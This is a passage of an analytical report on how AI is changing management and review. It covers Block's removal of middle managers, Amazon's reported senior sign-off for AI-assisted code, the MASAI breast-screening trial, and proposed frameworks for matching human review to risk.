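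Babina and colleagues come closest to isolating the effect of AI. Firms might invest in AI because they are already reorganising, so the researchers looked for differences in AI investment that had another source. Some firms had long recruited from universities that were strong in AI research before businesses took much interest in it. When demand for AI rose sharply, those firms found it easier to hire AI specialists. These firms also became flatter, even after the researchers allowed for the universities' general standing and strength in the rest of computer science.

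This makes it more likely that AI investment led to the change, though not necessarily by doing the managers' work. Babina and colleagues suggest that better predictions let employees solve more problems themselves, so firms needed fewer managers. They also found that these firms hired more people with technical degrees, possibly to develop new products. A company that opens a new line of business and staffs it mostly with young engineers becomes flatter even if every existing manager is as busy as before. The result held when the researchers allowed for sales growth and left out the AI specialists, which rules out the simplest version of this explanation but not all of it.

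When a company says AI allowed it to remove managers, it helps to know what work those managers did and who or what does it now. If they wrote progress reports and an AI system now compiles them, AI is a plausible cause. If the remaining managers have taken over the reports, the company could have made the cut without AI. Executives have some reason to prefer the first explanation, since it makes cost-cutting look like progress. Several people who told Goldman that AI is replacing management work also advise or train companies, so they have an interest in the change being large.

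A company may remove managers because it expects AI to do their work soon. AI is then part of the reason for the cuts, even though it has not yet replaced anyone. If the company is right, it has only moved early, but if AI can't do the work or needs more checking than expected, the remaining managers have to take on the work of those who left.

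## What happened when companies removed managers or added sign-offs?

In early 2026, Block and Amazon took very different approaches to supervising work done with AI. Block, an American payments company, cut more than 4,000 jobs and set out a plan to run without a permanent layer of middle managers. After several outages at its online store, Amazon reportedly told junior and mid-level engineers to get a senior colleague's approval for any change they made with AI's help, though it denies introducing such a rule. Neither company tested its approach against an alternative, so their cases are more useful for seeing how checking and authority moved than for deciding which approach is better.

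### Block cuts 4,000 jobs

Block owns the payment services Square and Cash App. In its *Q4 2025 Shareholder Letter*, published on 26 February 2026, chief executive Jack Dorsey announced that the company would cut its staff from over 10,000 people to just under 6,000. He argued that a much smaller team, using the AI tools Block was building, could do more and do it better. He predicted that most companies would make similar changes within a year.

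Block's leaders made the decision in less than three weeks. In *Jack Dorsey*, a podcast interview for the investment firm Sequoia, Dorsey said that AI coding tools had improved sharply in December 2025, and that his leadership team then agreed they would not build the company the same way today. They worked out how few people they needed to keep the service running, satisfy regulators, and grow while rebuilding the company around AI. They added a margin for mistakes, and Dorsey said they did make some. Amrita Ahuja, Block's finance and operations chief, told Fortune (2026) that no one in leadership had set a percentage target. Leaders were confident partly because a risk model that used to take a full quarter to build now took a fraction of that time.

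AI was probably not the only reason for the cuts. Block employed 13,000 people in late 2023, when Dorsey wrote that the company had grown much faster than its business. It cut about 1,000 jobs in January 2024 and 931 in March 2025, according to Baller Alert's *Block Layoffs Continue as Jack Dorsey Cuts Jobs Again*. Bloomberg's *Jack Dorsey's Block Slashes Nearly Half Its Staff in AI Bet* (2026) reports that the restructuring began while the share price was lagging. Business Insider interviewed seven employees, and none was clear how the transformation would happen, according to Bersin's *Is Block's Decision To Layoff 40% of Its Workforce A Bellwether* (2026).

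### A "world model" instead of managers

Dorsey gave a fuller explanation on 31 March in *From Hierarchy to Intelligence*, an essay written with Roelof Botha, a Sequoia partner who sits on Block's board. Munis (2026) described it as foreseeing the complete extinction of middle management. Dorsey and Botha argue that hierarchies exist mainly to move information. They say a leader can manage only three to eight people, so armies since Rome and companies since the early American railways have added layers to pass reports up and orders down, and each extra layer slows the information.

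Block's staff work remotely, so most of their decisions, discussions, plans and code leave a record. Dorsey and Botha want AI to turn these records into a continuously updated "world model" of the company, where any employee could look up what colleagues are building, what is stuck and where resources are going. A second model would cover customers, using data on how they spend, save, borrow and repay. An "intelligence layer" would then combine Block's basic services, such as payments and lending, into offers for particular customers.

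People would have one of three roles. Individual contributors are specialists who build and run the systems. Directly responsible individuals, or DRIs, each own a problem, such as why a certain group of merchants keeps leaving, and can call on specialists from across the company to solve it. Player-coaches help other people improve while still writing code or designing products. For now, specialists and DRIs report to a player-coach, but Dorsey expects coaching to become an assignment instead of a reporting line.

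Garicano's theory and the GitHub Copilot study give some support to the idea that a company needs fewer managers when employees can find what they need themselves. But Dorsey and Botha give far more attention to passing on information than to a hierarchy's other functions, such as catching errors, handling exceptions and assigning responsibility. The 1958 forecast that computers would eliminate middle managers had the same weakness.

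Other companies have tried to do without hierarchy and given up. Dorsey and Botha mention Spotify, which returned to more conventional management as it grew. Brian Halligan, who interviewed them for the podcast, once abolished job titles and organisation charts at the software company HubSpot and brought them back after about nine months. He thinks HubSpot lacked an intelligent system to help people make decisions. Dorsey and Botha say much the same about earlier attempts. Their argument is reasonable but hard to test until some company has run this way for several years.

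Block may also have cut two-fifths of its staff without removing a layer of management. Dorsey said the company had already set a cap of "me plus four" layers before the cuts, and afterwards he put the greatest depth at "probably five". He wanted to reach two or three layers by the end of 2026, and ideally to have all 6,000 people report to him. If every manager had the same number of direct reports, four layers below Dorsey would require eight or nine reports each, three layers about 18, and two layers about 77. By Dorsey and Botha's own account, nobody can manage that many people, so the plan depends on the world model taking over most of a manager's work.

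### How a loan, a dispute and a mistake would travel

Dorsey and Botha's main example resembles the bakery's loan. A restaurant is running short of cash ahead of a seasonal dip that the model has encountered before. The intelligence layer puts together a short-term loan, adjusts the repayments and offers it before the owner thinks of borrowing. Dorsey and Botha write of this and a similar example, "No product manager decided to build either solution."

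If the bakery took its payments through Square, its owner might get such an offer without filling in a form. The lending service would have compliance and performance targets, but Dorsey and Botha don't describe anyone approving the individual loan. This is the least novel part of their design. Block has used machine learning to underwrite loans for years, as Dorsey points out in Block's *Q2 2026 Shareholder Letter* (2026), and had ordinary managers while doing so. The system could miss the supermarket opening on the bakery's street until the bakery's sales fell. Dorsey and Botha expect people at the "edge" of the company to notice what the model can't, but their example doesn't include anyone visiting the shop.

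Decisions about Block's own work would also need fewer approvals. Suppose many bakeries want to track their flour stocks and the intelligence layer can't help them. In Dorsey and Botha's design, Block would use that failure to decide what to build next. A DRI could take up the problem and bring in specialists, who would get the background from the world model and settle the technical questions themselves. In a conventional company, a product manager might have to persuade several superiors first. Removing those approvals would bring Block closer to Sah and Stiglitz's polyarchy, in which more proposals go ahead, both good and bad.

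Suppose two DRIs want the same four lending engineers, one to stop merchants leaving and the other to reduce fraud. Dorsey and Botha give a DRI "full authority to pull resources" but don't say what happens when two DRIs want the same people. In a hierarchy, they would go to the manager above them both. The world model could show that both projects need the engineers, but it could not rank the projects unless somebody had entered the company's priorities.

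Botha suggested in the interview that the leadership would set this objective, probably as a combination of growth, profit per employee and customer satisfaction. Choosing the weights could settle many disputes in advance. If the first project would add three points to profit and the second would add five to satisfaction, the second wins when the goals count equally, but the first wins when profit counts double. Whoever chose the weights would therefore hold much of the real authority over the engineers.

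Disputes that the weights didn't settle might go to Dorsey, who called himself an "extra checkpoint" on whether the people around the system are working as they should. If all 6,000 employees reported to him and one in a hundred brought him a half-hour problem each week, he would spend 30 hours a week on those problems.

A mistake would be harder to trace. Suppose the bakery accepts the loan and stops paying after ten months. Dorsey said DRIs own outcomes and are accountable for them. But the DRI in the essay's example works on a problem for 90 days, so the person responsible when the system made the offer may have taken on two or three other problems by the time the payments stopped. The specialists who run the lending service and the intelligence layer also contributed to the offer. This is Thompson's problem of many hands, with fewer signatures to help establish who was responsible.

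Dorsey and Botha reserve ethical questions, unfamiliar situations and very high stakes for people, but someone has to recognise these cases first. In Block's design, that might be the system instead of a worker, and Dorsey and Botha don't explain how the system would recognise them. They also don't say who can overrule a DRI, or whether a specialist may refuse one.

In the interview, both men rejected the idea that AI would make most of the decisions. Dorsey said it would give people more context for making them. By Park's argument, that could still give the system a good deal of real authority. Botha hoped for a system that shows everyone the "ground truth" and removes office politics. But if the system is wrong about the company, everyone who relies on it could make the same mistake. Dorsey admitted that getting such models to predict what will happen is still "very much a research bet".

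### Faster code with fewer people

Block's evidence that the plan is working is mostly about speed. In Block's *Form 8-K* (2026), filed in May, Dorsey reported that by mid-April the company was making more than 2.5 times as many changes to its live software per engineer as in January. He also reported that problems after a change were over 40% less common in the first quarter than in the previous one. He credited both AI and a wider effort to make the software more reliable.

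The cuts could explain part of the increase per engineer. If Block dismissed 40% of its engineers and those people had made no changes, the average for the rest would be 1.67 times the old average without anyone working faster. To reach 2.5 times, the remaining engineers would still have to make at least 50% more changes than before. The gain is probably real, though AI makes it easy to produce many small changes, and the count doesn't measure their value.

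It is less clear that removing managers contributed to this, because Block could have introduced the same AI tools and kept its managers. In early April, AI tools reviewed over 90% of proposed changes. Block's own system, Builderbot, made 15% of the changes almost by itself, and people only made the final decision to release them. By June, AI agents were helping to write and review nearly all changes.

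When an analyst asked about the reorganisation at Block's second-quarter results in August, Dorsey said it was "definitely on track" and that the speed of releasing products was the biggest proof (StatementDog, *Block, Inc. (XYZ) 2026 Q2* transcript, 2026). *Block's Dorsey evangelizes AI reorganization for financial services* (Adams, 2026) reports that Dorsey thinks other businesses can copy the strategy.

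### A signed record of who did what

Dorsey's chief example of this speed was Buzz, a workspace where people and AI agents share the same channels. A very small team built it, and Block released it in July. Buzz also supplies some of the records that a company with few managers would need. Each message, approval, workflow step and code change goes into a single log as a "signed event". The participant's software signs it by using a secret key to produce a code that others can check but can't forge. Agents have their own identities and permissions, according to Techstrong AI, so the log can distinguish an agent's actions from those of the person using it.

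For a loan like the bakery's, such a log might show that one agent drafted the offer, another checked it, and a person approved it eleven seconds later. An auditor would learn more from this than from three signatures. The timing alone would raise doubts about how carefully the person had reviewed the offer.

Even if Block knew which agent made a mistake, it would still have to decide whether to hold responsible the person who gave the agent the task, the person who set its permissions or the DRI in charge of the problem. The log would help enforce that decision if Block made it in advance, but if Block waited until something went wrong, everyone in the log would have a reason to blame someone else.

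### Why profits don't settle the question

Block's profits rose after the cuts, but its growth had already been speeding up for a year. The table shows gross profit, which is what Block keeps after the direct costs of its services, and adjusted operating income, which leaves out restructuring and certain other charges.

| Quarter | Gross profit growth on a year earlier | Adjusted operating income |
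|---|---|---|
| January–March 2025 | 9% | $466 million |
| April–June 2025 | 14% | $550 million |
| July–September 2025 | 18% | $480 million |
| October–December 2025 | 24% | $588 million |
| January–March 2026 | 27% | $728 million |
| April–June 2026 | 25% | $864 million |
| July–September 2026 | 22% | $923 million |

Growth peaked in the quarter when Block announced the cuts, then slowed. The slowdown doesn't show that the cuts did harm, because Cash App lending had expanded so quickly in late 2025 that the same percentage growth became harder to achieve.

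Block's adjusted operating income nearly doubled between the third quarters of 2025 and 2026, rising by $443 million. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Block (XYZ) Q3 2026* (2026) attributes this almost entirely to Cash App lending, and Shaju and Srivastava (2026), in *Block raises full-year profit outlook as Cash App drives Q3 growth*, also point to steady consumer spending. But Block expects the February job cuts to save $800 million to $900 million a year, which, if spread evenly, is $200 million to $225 million a quarter, or about half of the increase. Block saves this money whether or not a world model does the work of the people it cut.

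The unadjusted figures are less impressive. Block made an operating loss of $172 million in the first quarter of 2026. It made $447 million in the second, slightly less than the $484 million of a year earlier. In the third quarter it took charges of $435 million, mostly for legal claims, and loan losses were rising. Legal claims often concern past conduct, and Block was lending 40% more than a year before, so these results aren't signs that supervision got worse. They do show that a bad decision can take a long time to affect a lender's accounts. If Block had stopped catching certain errors in March, its profits might not have shown it by September.

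On 4 November, the day after Block reported these results, it told more staff they were losing their jobs. Baller Alert, drawing on an internal message that Business Insider saw, reports that the cuts affected customer operations, risk operations and a learning and content unit. Block has not disclosed the total. The message mentioned "better tools" for routine tasks and some changes to reporting lines, but did not specifically mention AI.

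In February, Dorsey had argued for a single large cut because repeated rounds destroy morale and trust. He may have misjudged how many people Block needed, or the tools may have improved enough since then to replace more of them. The new cuts are weak evidence about the plan for managers, because the affected units mainly serve customers and handle risk. But Ahuja said the February plan was designed to protect capabilities that included risk work, so these cuts deserve more attention than their size alone might warrant.

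### Coinbase and Amazon also cut staff

In May 2026, the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase laid off 14% of its staff and replaced managers with "player-coaches", according to Fortune. The change sounds much like Block's, and it probably leaves less time for supervision. In a 40-hour week, a full-time manager with eight reports has five hours for each. A player-coach who spends half the week on her own work and has 18 reports has just over an hour for each. She could still give useful advice, but she couldn't check much of their work.

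Amazon began removing layers before either of them. In an October 2025 memo announcing layoffs, it said it needed "fewer layers" to "operate as quickly as possible" (CNN, 2026). By March 2026 it had laid off more than 30,000 people, according to a Financial Times figure cited in PC Gamer's *Amazon owns up to needing more human oversight over AI code*. That figure includes all kinds of staff, so we can't tell from it how many managers or layers Amazon cut. But Amazon had fewer people to share the work when it reportedly decided to add an approval.

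### Amazon's outages and the reported sign-off

In early March 2026, Amazon's retail website suffered several serious outages within a week. During one that lasted about six hours, millions of customers couldn't pay, open their accounts or see prices, according to Wharton's *Governing AI Agents*. Heise's *AI coding tools caused outages at Amazon* reports that the official cause was a faulty software update.

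The Financial Times saw a document Amazon had prepared for a meeting about the outages. It described a series of incidents with a "high blast radius", meaning that a single fault did widespread damage, and listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor. Fortune (2026) adds that someone deleted that phrase before the meeting, but that the Financial Times had seen both versions. Junior and mid-level engineers would reportedly need a senior engineer to sign off on any AI-assisted change. Legal Insurrection's *Amazon Implements 90-Day Code Safety Reset after AI-Related Incidents* also reports a 90-day "code safety reset".

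Amazon disputes much of this. It says that only one of the incidents involved an AI tool and none involved code that AI had written. In that case, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that the tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki page. Amazon also says that the meeting was a routine weekly review and that reports of new approval requirements for engineers using AI tools are false.

The two accounts of the cause may differ less than they appear to. If an engineer changes a system on an AI tool's advice, someone could reasonably call this an "AI-assisted change" even though the engineer typed every line. The disagreement about the approval rule is harder to resolve. The Financial Times relied on internal documents, but Amazon says the newspaper later corrected some of its claims. Amazon knows its own rules but has an interest in downplaying the matter. Quinn (2026), in *2 Ways to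 Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)*, noted that this was Amazon's second public rebuttal of the newspaper in three weeks, and took it as a sign of defensiveness. An executive may have announced a rule that Amazon never adopted as general policy.

If the 90-day reset began with the meeting, around 10 March, it should have ended in early June. It is harder to establish what happened to the sign-off rule, because Amazon says the rule never existed and so is unlikely to announce its end. Showing whether senior sign-offs prevented any outages would require figures from before and after.

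### Would a senior engineer have caught the mistake?

In the incident Amazon describes, a person accepted a system's recommendation. A senior engineer asked to approve the result might have remembered that the wiki page was out of date. But if they had checked the same page or asked the same tool, they would probably have agreed with the mistake, and their approval would only have added delay.

The same kind of mistake could happen at Block. Its world model would draw on internal documents, messages and plans, and people across the company would rely on its answers, so an outdated page could mislead many of them at once. Experienced managers often know which documents nobody follows any more. A company that removes these managers may lose that knowledge unless someone writes it down or deletes the documents.

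Amazon said its systems had allowed an error to have a broader impact than it should have, which also suggests a remedy that needs no extra approver. A company can limit the damage from any single change, for instance by releasing it to a small share of customers first and stopping if something breaks. The branch manager's $50,000 signing limit similarly caps what the bank can lose on a loan that she approves alone, though it doesn't improve her judgement.

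The reported rule also depends on whether an engineer used AI and how senior they are, and neither is a very good guide to risk. If AI helped with nearly all of Amazon's changes, as it did at Block by June, senior engineers would have to sign off on nearly all of their junior colleagues' work. The time spent on reviews could cancel out the time AI saved, especially after large layoffs. If AI helped with only some changes, a junior engineer in a hurry could avoid the wait by not mentioning that they used it. A senior engineer's own AI-assisted change would need no second opinion under the rule, however many customers it affected.

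### Who checks and who answers

The two companies' approaches partly overlap. In April, people at Block still decided whether to release the changes that Builderbot had made almost alone. But AI had usually reviewed a change before that decision, whereas Amazon reportedly wanted a more experienced person to look at it. An AI reviewer can compare a change with far more code than an engineer could read, which should help with faults that spread from one system to another, while a senior engineer is more likely to know something that nobody recorded.

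Block's approach leaves less human attention for each change. Suppose an engineer used to spend half an hour on each of ten changes a week. With 2.5 times as many changes and the same five hours, she would have 12 minutes for each. Better automated review could make up for this, and the drop in problems after changes fits that explanation. But that measure covers only faults that somebody recognized as incidents, so it wouldn't include working software that carried out an unfair lending rule.

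Amazon's reported rule would give junior engineers' changes more human attention but slow them down, because a change that needs ten minutes of a senior engineer's time may sit in a queue for half a day. That delay is worth accepting to catch a fault that could close the shop for six hours, but it is excessive for a spelling correction. As reported, the rule would apply equally to both.

A sign-off would also put a senior engineer's name on each change. This would give junior staff some protection from blame, but a senior engineer with dozens of changes to approve could become a "moral crumple zone", taking the blame for a system she had little time to check. Amazon blamed its incident on "user error" by an engineering team and said the cause was unrelated to AI, although it also faulted its own safeguards. It didn't say who should have updated the wiki page or who had allowed the AI tool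 to rely on it.

At Block, a directly responsible individual (DRI) is supposed to answer for the outcome, and Buzz can record the steps that led to it. That record could explain a failure more fairly than naming the last person who approved the decision. But someone would need time to read it and enough authority over the DRI to act on it, and in most companies that is a manager's job.

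## Which ways of dividing review between people and AI have been tested?

An organisation can use AI to choose which cases people review and how many people review each one. By contrast, Amazon's reported rule would have sent every AI-assisted change by a junior engineer to a senior one, and a layered chain sends every loan to every approver. The best test of letting AI choose is a Swedish trial of breast cancer screening in more than 100,000 women. Most of the similar designs proposed for offices in 2026 have not been tested in the field.

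### One reader or two

In Swedish screening, two radiologists normally read each mammogram (breast X-ray). They can send a difficult case to a consensus meeting, where two radiologists decide together whether to recall the woman for more tests. Under this system, radiologists recall about 2% of women, so the second reading can rarely change the result. Breast radiologists are also in short supply.

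The MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) used AI to eliminate most second readings of mammograms. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) describes the method. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the trial randomly assigned 105,934 women at four sites to standard double reading or AI-supported reading. In the AI-supported group, a system called Transpara scored each scan from 1 to 10 for cancer risk. One radiologist read scans scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The radiologists could see the score from the start but were supposed to examine the scan before turning on Transpara's marks on suspicious areas. They made the final decision in every case.

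| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| False alarms | 772 | 765 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Share of these cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |

Radiologists did 44% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers (margin of error 9% to 51%). Most of the extra cancers were small invasive tumours that had not spread to the lymph nodes.

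The trial's main measure was the number of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a screening has missed them and before the next screening, or within two years. This number should rise if single readers overlook more tumours. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, report 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without. The researchers had decided in advance to accept the new method if they could rule out an increase of 20% or more, and they ruled out any increase above 18%. This suggests that cutting the readings by nearly half did not lead to many more missed cancers. Lund University, in *AI support in breast cancer screening*, reports "fewer missed cancer cases", but the difference between 82 cases with AI and 93 without could easily be due to chance.

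The benefit of the extra detections is less certain. AI-supported screening found 76 more cancers, but was followed by only 11 fewer interval cancers. Chance aside, the other 65 would have been found later, perhaps at the next screening, or would never have caused any trouble. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, points out that the trial did not measure deaths or overdiagnosis (finding cancers that would never have done harm). Reassuringly, the AI-supported group did not have more low-grade tumours of the milk ducts, the kind most likely to be harmless.

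The workload figure measures the number of readings, not the time spent on them. A radiologist who reads alone and then checks the AI's marks may take longer over each scan, but each reading would have to take 79% longer to cancel out the saving, which seems unlikely.

Fewer readings may have found more cancers because Transpara both sorted the scans and showed radiologists where to look. The trial introduced both at once, so it can't separate their effects. Hernström and colleagues also wanted the score to make radiologists less willing to recall women with low-risk scans and more willing to recall those with high-risk ones. Radiologists still used their own judgement. They were supposed to recall women whose scans were in roughly the riskiest 1%, except for obvious false alarms, but they recalled only 39% of these women.

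*AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes ScreenTrustCAD, another Swedish study, in which two radiologists read each scan without seeing the AI's result. If the AI's score passed a set level, the scan went to a consensus meeting even when neither radiologist had flagged it. The three readers together did better than two. This arrangement preserves the independence that approvers lose when they all see the same recommendation first, but it adds to the radiologists' work.

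### What managers could copy

A bank could match the number of approvers to the risk, as the MASAI trial did. The bakery's bank routes loans by size, so a $60,000 loan to a very safe borrower goes to the credit committee, while a $45,000 loan to a struggling one needs only the branch manager's approval. The bank could instead send the committee the riskiest tenth of loans, whatever their size, and let the branch manager approve the rest. A person would still look at every file, as a radiologist did in the trial.

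But two radiologists are peers and do the same job with the same images, so removing the second mostly removes a repeated check. The branch manager and the committee know different things, and a risk score calculated from the bakery's own file would not show that the case needed the committee's wider view. Managers also supervise the people whose proposals they check, and an officer who knows that nobody senior will read his file may put less work into it.

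Hospitals can also find out who was right, because women whom radiologists recall have further tests, and a cancer registry records tumours that later appear in women who were not recalled. A bank could compare defaults on loans that needed one approval with defaults on loans that needed two, but it could not count the rejected applicants who would have repaid under each arrangement.

Even with good records, the sorting can change without anyone at the hospital deciding to change it. Transpara's supplier had set the scores so that each would go to about a tenth of scans, but only 7.2% of scans in the trial scored 10. A software update can also change the sorting. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compared two versions of a mammogram AI model. The older version gave the top score to 87.1% of the cancers that screening had found, and the newer one to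 93.5%. Both gave it to only about 45% of interval cancers, which screening had missed, so more than half of them would not have qualified for a second reader under MASAI's rule.

### Letting clear cases through

Automated lending can go further than MASAI by deciding some cases with no human involvement. The lender sets two thresholds for the estimated risk of default. A rule approves applicants below the lower threshold and refuses those above the upper one, and a person decides the cases in between.

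An example shows how a bank might choose the thresholds. Take the earlier figures of $5,000 earned on a good loan and $30,000 lost on a bad one, and let *p* be the chance of default. Without a review, the bank should lend when *p* is below one in seven, or about 14%. Now suppose a manager who reviews a file can spot a fifth of the cases the rule would get wrong, and makes no new mistakes. When the rule would lend, her review is worth

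0.2 × *p* × $30,000 = $6,000*p*,

and when it would refuse, her review is worth

0.2 × (1 − *p*) × $5,000 = $1,000(1 − *p*).

If a review costs $300, the reviewer should see every application with a risk between 5% and 70%, but if it costs $600, she should see only those between 10% and 40%. The bakery, at 6%, gets a human review at $300 and an automatic loan at $600. A review is worth the most, about $860, at the risk level where the rule switches from lending to refusing.

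The bank could also route cases by the system's confidence. A 6% risk estimate may be based on thousands of similar bakeries or on a dozen, and the bank might want a person to review the second kind. This works only if the system's confidence is lower in the cases it is more likely to get wrong. A supermarket that isn't in the file wouldn't lower the system's confidence, so the bakery could pass both tests and get its loan without anyone noticing the problem.

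Some systems already work without a human check. Sánchez describes a trial in which AI screened 900 people with diabetes for eye disease, with no specialist checking its results at the time. It detected 87.2% of those with the disease and correctly cleared 90.7% of those without it. In lending, the German bank's CleverLoan system also ran without a human check, and defaults reportedly fell. Neither system left a middle band of cases for people to decide, so neither shows where the thresholds for that band should be.

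If managers review only a middle band, no manager has approved the loans that go through automatically. Whoever set the thresholds should answer for those loans, and at CleverLoan that was partly the supplier's management board. The bank could check that the lower threshold still works by comparing defaults with the estimates and having managers review a random sample of automatic approvals. Checking the upper threshold is harder because the bank would have to lend to some applicants whose risk is above it. At a 30% risk of default, the bank would lose an average of $5,500 per loan, or about $110,000 in a test of 20 loans.

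### When AI produces more than people can review

Software companies have a strong reason to sort their reviews, because AI agents write code much faster than people can check it. *Beyond Code Generation* (Bhati, 2026) cites research by Demirer, Musolff and Yang on more than 100,000 developers. Coding agents that work on their own raised the number of commits (saved sets of changes) by 180%, but projects by only 50% and releases by 30%. At those rates, a team that used to make 100 commits for each release would now make about 215.

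Bhati takes this as a sign that the bottleneck has moved from writing code to reviewing, testing and releasing it. The figures fit that view but can't show how much of the delay comes from review. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, assumes that reviewers at large organisations were scarce before coding agents came into use.

Bhati recommends matching the amount of review to the risk of the change. A dangerous change might need automated security checks, tests, approval from the team that owns the code, and a trial release to a few users, while a correction to the documentation might need very little review. This approach is more selective than Amazon's reported sign-off, but Bhati's paper reviews other people's research and does not test it.

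Meta has tested using software to filter AI's work before people review it. Its TestGen-LLM tool writes tests for computer code, then automatically discards those that don't run, don't pass reliably or don't check anything new. At Instagram, only 25% of the generated tests checked additional code. Across several trials at Meta, engineers accepted 73% of the tests the tool recommended. The filter saves reviewers from reading many useless tests, but it requires work that a computer can check immediately, which isn't possible with a loan application.

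### Tightening review after errors

Bara (2026), in *HAIF*, proposes a Human-AI Integration Framework in which AI earns lighter review through good results and loses it after mistakes. It has four tiers:

| Tier | What people check |
|---|---|
| 1 | A person does the work with AI's help, so checking is part of the job |
| 2 | Every AI output before anyone uses it |
| 3 | A sample afterwards, starting at 20% |
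| 4 | Exceptions, with occasional audits |

A team chooses the tier based on how well defined the task is, how easily someone can verify the result, how much harm an error would do, and how well the AI has done this task before. Moving up from the first tier takes at least three work cycles, the next step takes five, and the last takes eight. Moving down is immediate after a critical error or after two cycles with too many errors. Any team member can order a move down without permission.

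Expense claims could reach the fourth tier because they follow clear rules, someone can check them against receipts, and most mistakes cost little. A large bakery loan would not even reach the first, because Bara's rules keep AI out of work that is both hard to verify and very harmful to get wrong. This exclusion makes sense because the framework relies on errors coming to light quickly. With two-week cycles, a system could climb from the first tier to the last in 32 weeks. The bakery in the earlier example stopped paying after ten months, so the bank might have relaxed its checks completely before it saw the first bad loan.

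Sampling can also miss errors that are easy to verify. If two of 100 expense claims are wrong, a 20% sample has only a 36% chance of including at least one of them. Bara therefore suggests other ways to notice drift, such as planting known errors to see whether reviewers catch them and having teams regularly do some of the work without AI to keep their skills. Sánchez cites a study that supports regular work without AI. After doctors began using AI routinely in colonoscopies, the share of unassisted examinations in which they found precancerous growths fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The study only compared results before and after, so AI may not have caused the whole decline.

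In Bara's design, every output has a named human owner, even if nobody reads it. Bara argues that if only a process is accountable, nobody has enough reason to keep the checks working. But the owner could become a moral crumple zone, taking the blame for failures she had little control over, unless she can also set the tier and the sampling rate. The team sets both together in this design.

One of Bara's rules would move AI down a tier when the team lacks the capacity to check its work, which could make a shortage of reviewers worse. If checking a claim takes six minutes, going from sampling 20 of 100 claims to checking them all raises review time from two hours to ten. The team would then have to give the AI fewer claims. Bara has not tested the framework in practice and describes the thresholds as estimates.

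### Giving the recommendation a weight

An organisation could also let a recommendation count in part. In Dixon (2026), in *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty*, the decision is a weighted average:

executed = α × AI + (1 − α) × reference.

The reference is the recommendation of an independently validated process, and α ranges from 0, where the AI's proposal has no effect, to 1, where it alone determines the result. If the AI system recommends a $60,000 loan for the bakery and the bank's older method recommends $40,000, an α of 0.7 gives $54,000.

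In Dixon's design, α falls when a warning measure called Belief-at-Risk rises. The measure multiplies three things:

Belief-at-Risk = *H* × (1 + *D*) × *C*.

*H* measures how uncertain the organisation is about current conditions, from 0 to 1. *D* measures how far its beliefs have just moved, and *C* is the loss it expects under those beliefs. Suppose the expected loss per bakery loan is $1,000 in normal conditions and $10,000 in bad ones. If the bank has long put the chance of bad conditions at 10%, *H* is 0.47, *D* is 0 and *C* is 1.9 (in thousands of dollars), so Belief-at-Risk is about 0.9. If its estimate jumps to 30%, these become 0.88, 0.15 and 3.7, and Belief-at-Risk rises to about 3.8.

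Dixon chooses α by looking ahead over many decisions and weighing several costs. A simplified version for one decision gives

α = (*v* − λ × Belief-at-Risk) / (2*m*),

kept between 0 and 1. Here *v* is the expected benefit of following the AI system completely, *m* is the cost of departing completely from the reference, and λ is how much the institution minds the risk. The table uses a *v* of 4, an *m* of 2 and a λ of 1.

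| Chance of bad conditions | Belief-at-Risk | α | Loan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady at 10% | 0.89 | 0.78 | $55,500 |
| Has just risen from 10% to 30% | 3.76 | 0.06 | $41,200 |
| Steady at 30% | 3.26 | 0.18 | $43,700 |

The institution chooses λ to set how cautious it is. A bank that doubled λ from 1 to 2 would lend $51,100 in the first case. The weighting can also change who reviews the loan. At $55,500, the loan would go to the credit committee, but at $41,200 it would be within the branch manager's $50,000 limit. Unless the bank also changed its escalation rule, the committee would not review the loan when the warning measure was highest.

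Averaging makes sense for amounts but not for yes-or-no choices. If the AI recommends $60,000 and the reference method recommends refusing, an α of one half produces a $30,000 loan. The bakery would be in debt with enough money for only half a shop, which may be worse than either proposal. No one proposed that loan, and the formula doesn't specify who is accountable for it. The bank would have to name the person who chose λ.

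Belief-at-Risk can detect some kinds of drift, such as unstable or conflicting evidence, but it is less useful when the AI is confidently wrong. The bank's beliefs about conditions come partly from the AI, so if the AI wrongly gives strong evidence that conditions are normal, both the uncertainty and the expected loss can fall. The bank would then give the AI more weight, although it would not do so merely because the AI declared more confidence. Dixon's design also tracks the AI's past reliability, and the bank would have to detect the problem from that record.

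Dixon tested the policy in simulations and on historical market data. In the simulations, it beat five simpler rules when the AI was good, improving or unreliable in places, but a rule that moved quickly towards the reference did better when the AI was consistently poor. The score was based on much the same goals that the policy was designed to meet, which favours the policy. The policy may also be harder to apply to lending, because a bank can't easily take back part of a loan, while an investment can change size every day.

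### Charging for reviewers' time

Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, starts from the opposite end and limits how much work reaches the reviewers. The proposal is for patent offices, courts and scientific journals, where anyone can submit something and AI makes submissions cheap to write. Review can keep up only if

*V* × *L* ≤ *C*,

where *V* is the number of submissions, *L* the time each one needs and *C* the reviewers' available time. If the load grows by 30% a year, doubling the number of reviewers postpones the overload by only 2.6 years. Slowing the growth helps for longer.

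Naito would charge for features that a computer can count, so that nobody has to judge the content first. For example, a patent application with three times the usual number of claims and twice the usual length would score 3 × 2 = 6. If the threshold were 2, the score would be three times the threshold, so the applicant would have to wait six hours (three times a base of two hours) at an office that checks identities before the application could join the queue. Naito chose time over money because a fee large enough to deter a rich company would shut out many other applicants. Naito uses the wait only to show that such a charge is possible, and does not recommend adopting it as it stands.

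Some evidence suggests that people respond to charges of this kind. After the European Patent Office introduced fees for extra claims in 2008, applicants made fewer claims. But applications have grown longer for two decades at offices that charge for claims and not effectively for length. Naito's score combines several features to make this kind of workaround harder, though AI should make it easier to rewrite a document to fit the rules.

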